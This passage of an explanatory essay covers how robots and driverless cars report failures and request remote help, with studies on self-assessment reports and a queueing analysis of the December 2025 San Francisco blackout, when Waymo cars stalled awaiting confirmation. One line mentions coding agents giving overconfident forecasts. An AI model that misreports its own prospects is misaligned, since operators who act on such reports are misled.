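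The designer chooses what the feedback contains. Nav2's feedback includes the distance remaining and, as a rough measure of effort, the number of recovery attempts. A failed task can also return an error code. But an operator can't learn from the final status alone why the robot stopped, what it has tried, what it could still do, or what help it needs.

A fuller report from the icy curb might contain the following:

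| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Stalled for 3 minutes, 400 m from the customer |
| Evidence | The wheels are turning, but the cameras show no movement |
| Likely cause | Ice, not confirmed |
| Effort | Six attempts, where one is normal |
| Time left | The food is late in 10 minutes, and the battery lasts 40 |
| Options | Try again, wait, or back up and take a 300 m detour |
| Help needed | Permission to back up into the road |
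| If nobody answers | Two more attempts, then wait with lights on |

The robot should report the evidence separately from the likely cause because it may have measured correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. If the operator looks at the camera image and sees a strap caught around the axle, the measurements are still useful, but another attempt could damage the motor.

The time left helps an operator decide which of several requests to answer first. A robot that can wait 40 minutes is less urgent than one that will block a level crossing in two minutes. The last row shows what will happen if the operator doesn't reply, which is often all a busy person needs to know.

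Eight rows are too many to show in every message. The operator could at first see only the state, the help needed and the time left, and open the rest if the decision is difficult.

### How people respond to a robot's reports

In a 2022 study, Conlon and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when a robot first reports its confidence. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves, or abort. They could see only the area around the robot and places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself.

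Each participant started a task with 5 points toward a cash bonus. Failure cost all 5 points and aborting cost 3. Driving the robot by hand cost 0.1 points per square, so driving 30 squares cost as much as aborting. This gave participants a reason to rely on the robot when it was likely to succeed.

Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that chose its moves at random half the time. Separately, some received the robot's actual self-assessment, and others received a confidence label chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

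Teams failed significantly less often with real self-assessments than with no report. They also aborted more often, perhaps because they learned from a bad forecast that the task was hard. Each participant did about eight tasks, and the statistical test treated these as independent, so the result is somewhat less certain than its p-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

The reports hardly changed how much people said they trusted the robot. Conlon and colleagues found small increases in trust in its capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25), but these could easily be due to chance. By contrast, participants whose robot drove well rated it about one standard deviation higher on both scales. A warning that the robot will probably fall into a crater should make its operator less willing to rely on it, so the lack of a clear increase in trust doesn't mean the reports failed.

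What people did is a better test than what they said. Conlon and colleagues measured the division of control as:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 20 moves and the person makes 10, the result is about 0.33. It is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the person does. Participants took over more of the driving when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, and they tended to do so even when the reports were inaccurate.

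Operators who act on whatever the robot reports can be misled by overconfident forecasts like those of the coding agents. But Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of failures, so they didn't show whether a bad report is worse than no report.

A robot can also communicate through motion. Kwon, Huang and Dragan had robots show what they were trying to do and why they couldn't do it (*Expressing Robot Incapability*, 2018). Their program searches for the motion that most resembles success within the robot's physical limits. If an arm grips a box that is too heavy to lift and then stops, a bystander may think it has finished or broken down. If it instead strains upward while the box stays on the floor, the bystander can see that it is trying to lift the box and that the box is too heavy.

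In a user study, these motions helped people understand both points, improved their opinion of the robot, and made them more willing to work with it in future. The method suits people nearby who can't read the robot's messages. Graham Smith similarly understood the delivery robot's problem from its wheels, which spun without moving it. A remote operator with 20 robots needs a message instead, because nobody can watch that many for meaningful gestures.

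When operators have to choose a remedy, the explanation should include the circumstances of the failure. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied explanations that help users assist a robot. An earlier version, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), compared two kinds of explanation for a robot that picks up objects and puts them elsewhere. An action-based explanation might be "I could not pick up the cup", to which a context-based one might add "because the milk carton is in front of it".

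The study measured whether non-experts understood the fault and whether they chose the right remedy. Context-based explanations led to significantly better choices of remedy than action-based ones or the baseline. A person who knows only that the robot failed to pick up the cup might tell it to try again, while one who knows about the carton can move it. But the explanation helps only if the robot has identified the right cause. If the cup is glued to the table and the robot confidently reports the carton as the cause, the helper will fix the wrong thing.

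### What to measure

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, divides the exchange between a robot and a person into a cycle of four stages and lists things to measure at each. Some of these measures appear below, with examples from the curb.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
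| The robot assesses its ability | It expects to climb the curb and can't | Predicted and actual completion times, repeated attempts |
| The robot communicates the assessment | The alert is late or buried in detail | Delay, clutter, completeness |
| The person interprets it | The operator thinks the battery is flat | Time to understand, accuracy of the operator's expectations |
| The robot perceives the person's response | It keeps climbing while the operator tries to back it up | Corrections, interventions, the operator's workload |

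The cycle then repeats. If the operator asks what is blocking the wheels, the robot can send a clearer report, and if someone clears the ice, it can reassess its chances.

Measuring each stage separately shows where to make improvements. Suppose operators rescue a stalled robot after ten minutes on average. If the robot takes nine of those minutes to detect the stall, a better display won't help much. But if it sends an alert after 20 seconds and operators spend nine minutes working out what the alert means, a faster stall detector would save at most 20 seconds.

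Norton and colleagues consider a person who assigned the robot its task and works with it. They deliberately leave out bystanders, who may need information just as urgently. A firefighter behind a stopped robotaxi needs to know whether it is about to move, but didn't request the trip and can't see the car's messages.

### Many machines and few operators

Even a clear request for help has to wait if every operator is busy. Suppose six operators support 100 cars, each car drives for 30 minutes on average between requests, and each request takes one minute on average to answer. The fleet then makes about 3.2 requests a minute, and the operators can handle six. If the requests come at random times and vary randomly in length, the average wait is about three seconds.

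If each car drives for only 3 minutes between requests, the fleet would make 25 requests a minute with no waiting, about four times what the operators can handle. The queue then grows until most of the cars are in it. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the rate eventually settles at six a minute.

Each car now gets an answer once every 100/6 minutes, or about 16.7 minutes. It spends 3 of those minutes driving and 1 being helped, which leaves about 12.7 minutes of waiting. When all the operators are busy, the general formula is:

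average wait ≈ (cars × minutes per request / operators) − minutes of driving − minutes per request

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars driving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 seconds | 97 |
| 10 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 60 |
| 3 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 18 |

The service loses its spare capacity abruptly. With 30 minutes between requests, the operators are busy just over half the time and the service seems to have plenty of room for more work, but it has none once the interval falls below about 16 minutes.

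Waiting time is a much better warning sign of the collapse than the operators' output. As four fifths of the fleet stopped driving, the number of requests answered per minute would nearly double, from 3.2 to 6, so a manager who tracked only output would think things were improving.

Avoiding the queue entirely with 3 minutes between requests would take at least 25 operators. Answering urgent requests first may be cheaper. With six busy operators, one becomes free every ten seconds on average, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost at once if its request made the urgency clear, instead of waiting as long as a safely parked car.

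Staffing plans are most likely to fail when many machines need help for the same reason. On an ordinary day, one car needs help with a badly parked van and another with a confusing traffic cone, and their requests are roughly independent. In a power cut, hundreds of cars reach dark traffic lights within the same hour and need the same help. The company can answer once for the whole fleet if someone notices that the requests have a common cause.

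### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The lights warned other drivers but did not show whether a car would soon move again or needed a tow truck.

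Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may still ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young. On one day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The waiting cars stayed where they were and added to the congestion.

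Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a more detailed account, and the city's transport agency filed its own in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to deal with a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
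| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have the car moved |
| About 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service |
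| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately, because the cars that were already stuck still needed help.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could make several. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

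According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is a poor measure of disruption because it leaves out how long the cars were stopped. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drives on counts the same as one that pauses for two minutes. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more, but the city's records show at least four cases in which first responders moved a car.

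Waymo didn't publish how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company also declined at first to give the regulator the number of stalled cars. Waymo released the total three weeks later.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks many more cases went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency.

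Emergency dispatchers, the people most affected, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later hearing by the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The backup channel therefore failed at the same time as the main one.

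Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' own software. This seems right. The cars stopped when unsure and asked for help, as their designers intended, but the company couldn't answer quickly enough.

Koopman argued that the Cruise car should have waited for remote staff after its collision, and the blackout doesn't contradict that. A car that may have a person underneath it should stay still for as long as necessary. At a dark traffic light, a car can safely wait for a minute or so, but waiting becomes harmful as traffic builds up behind it. A better default there might be to wait briefly and then pull over if there is room.

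Waymo had a smaller warning before the combination of circumstances it called a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo also had information about the blackout long before the backlog. Traffic lights had been dark since noon, and its buildings had lost power by about 3 p.m. Each request concerned a single junction, so someone had to combine the requests with this evidence to see that hundreds more were likely.

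### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had set up a fleet-wide runtime monitor, an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It should help the company react sooner, but a rise in requests is a fairly late sign. During the December blackout, an alert based on the number of dark signals could have come hours earlier.

Waymo can now also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there send fewer requests when crossing dark junctions. This deals with the cause of the queue and is probably more useful than a modest increase in staff. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't give numbers.

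According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously, so they may miss a car that doesn't recognise it is stuck. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, a queue would build once cars averaged more than about one request every 43 minutes.

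Outsiders can't check how close the company comes to that limit. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often these workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Distance was probably not the main problem in December, though one city supervisor objected at the March hearing that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo gives a typical one-way network delay of 0.15 seconds for its US centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, and the extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car waits several minutes for an answer.

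California also adopted new rules in April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they require companies to:

- respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds
- direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order
- meet standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff
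- report data on immobilised vehicles

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline's failure, but a San Francisco fire official said at the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters get through to them. Regulators should therefore also measure the time from the first call until the road is clear.

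The rule on emergency zones addresses another problem from the blackout. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the city asked companies to avoid the area around a fire. At 5:43, dispatchers were calling Waymo about a car that completely blocked a nearby street. The rule makes such requests binding, but an order can't free a car that is already stuck.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking an area as having no power doesn't help a car deal with deep water. An alert triggered when many cars stall in the same area, whatever the reason, would cover both the power outage and the flooding, and perhaps the next emergency too.
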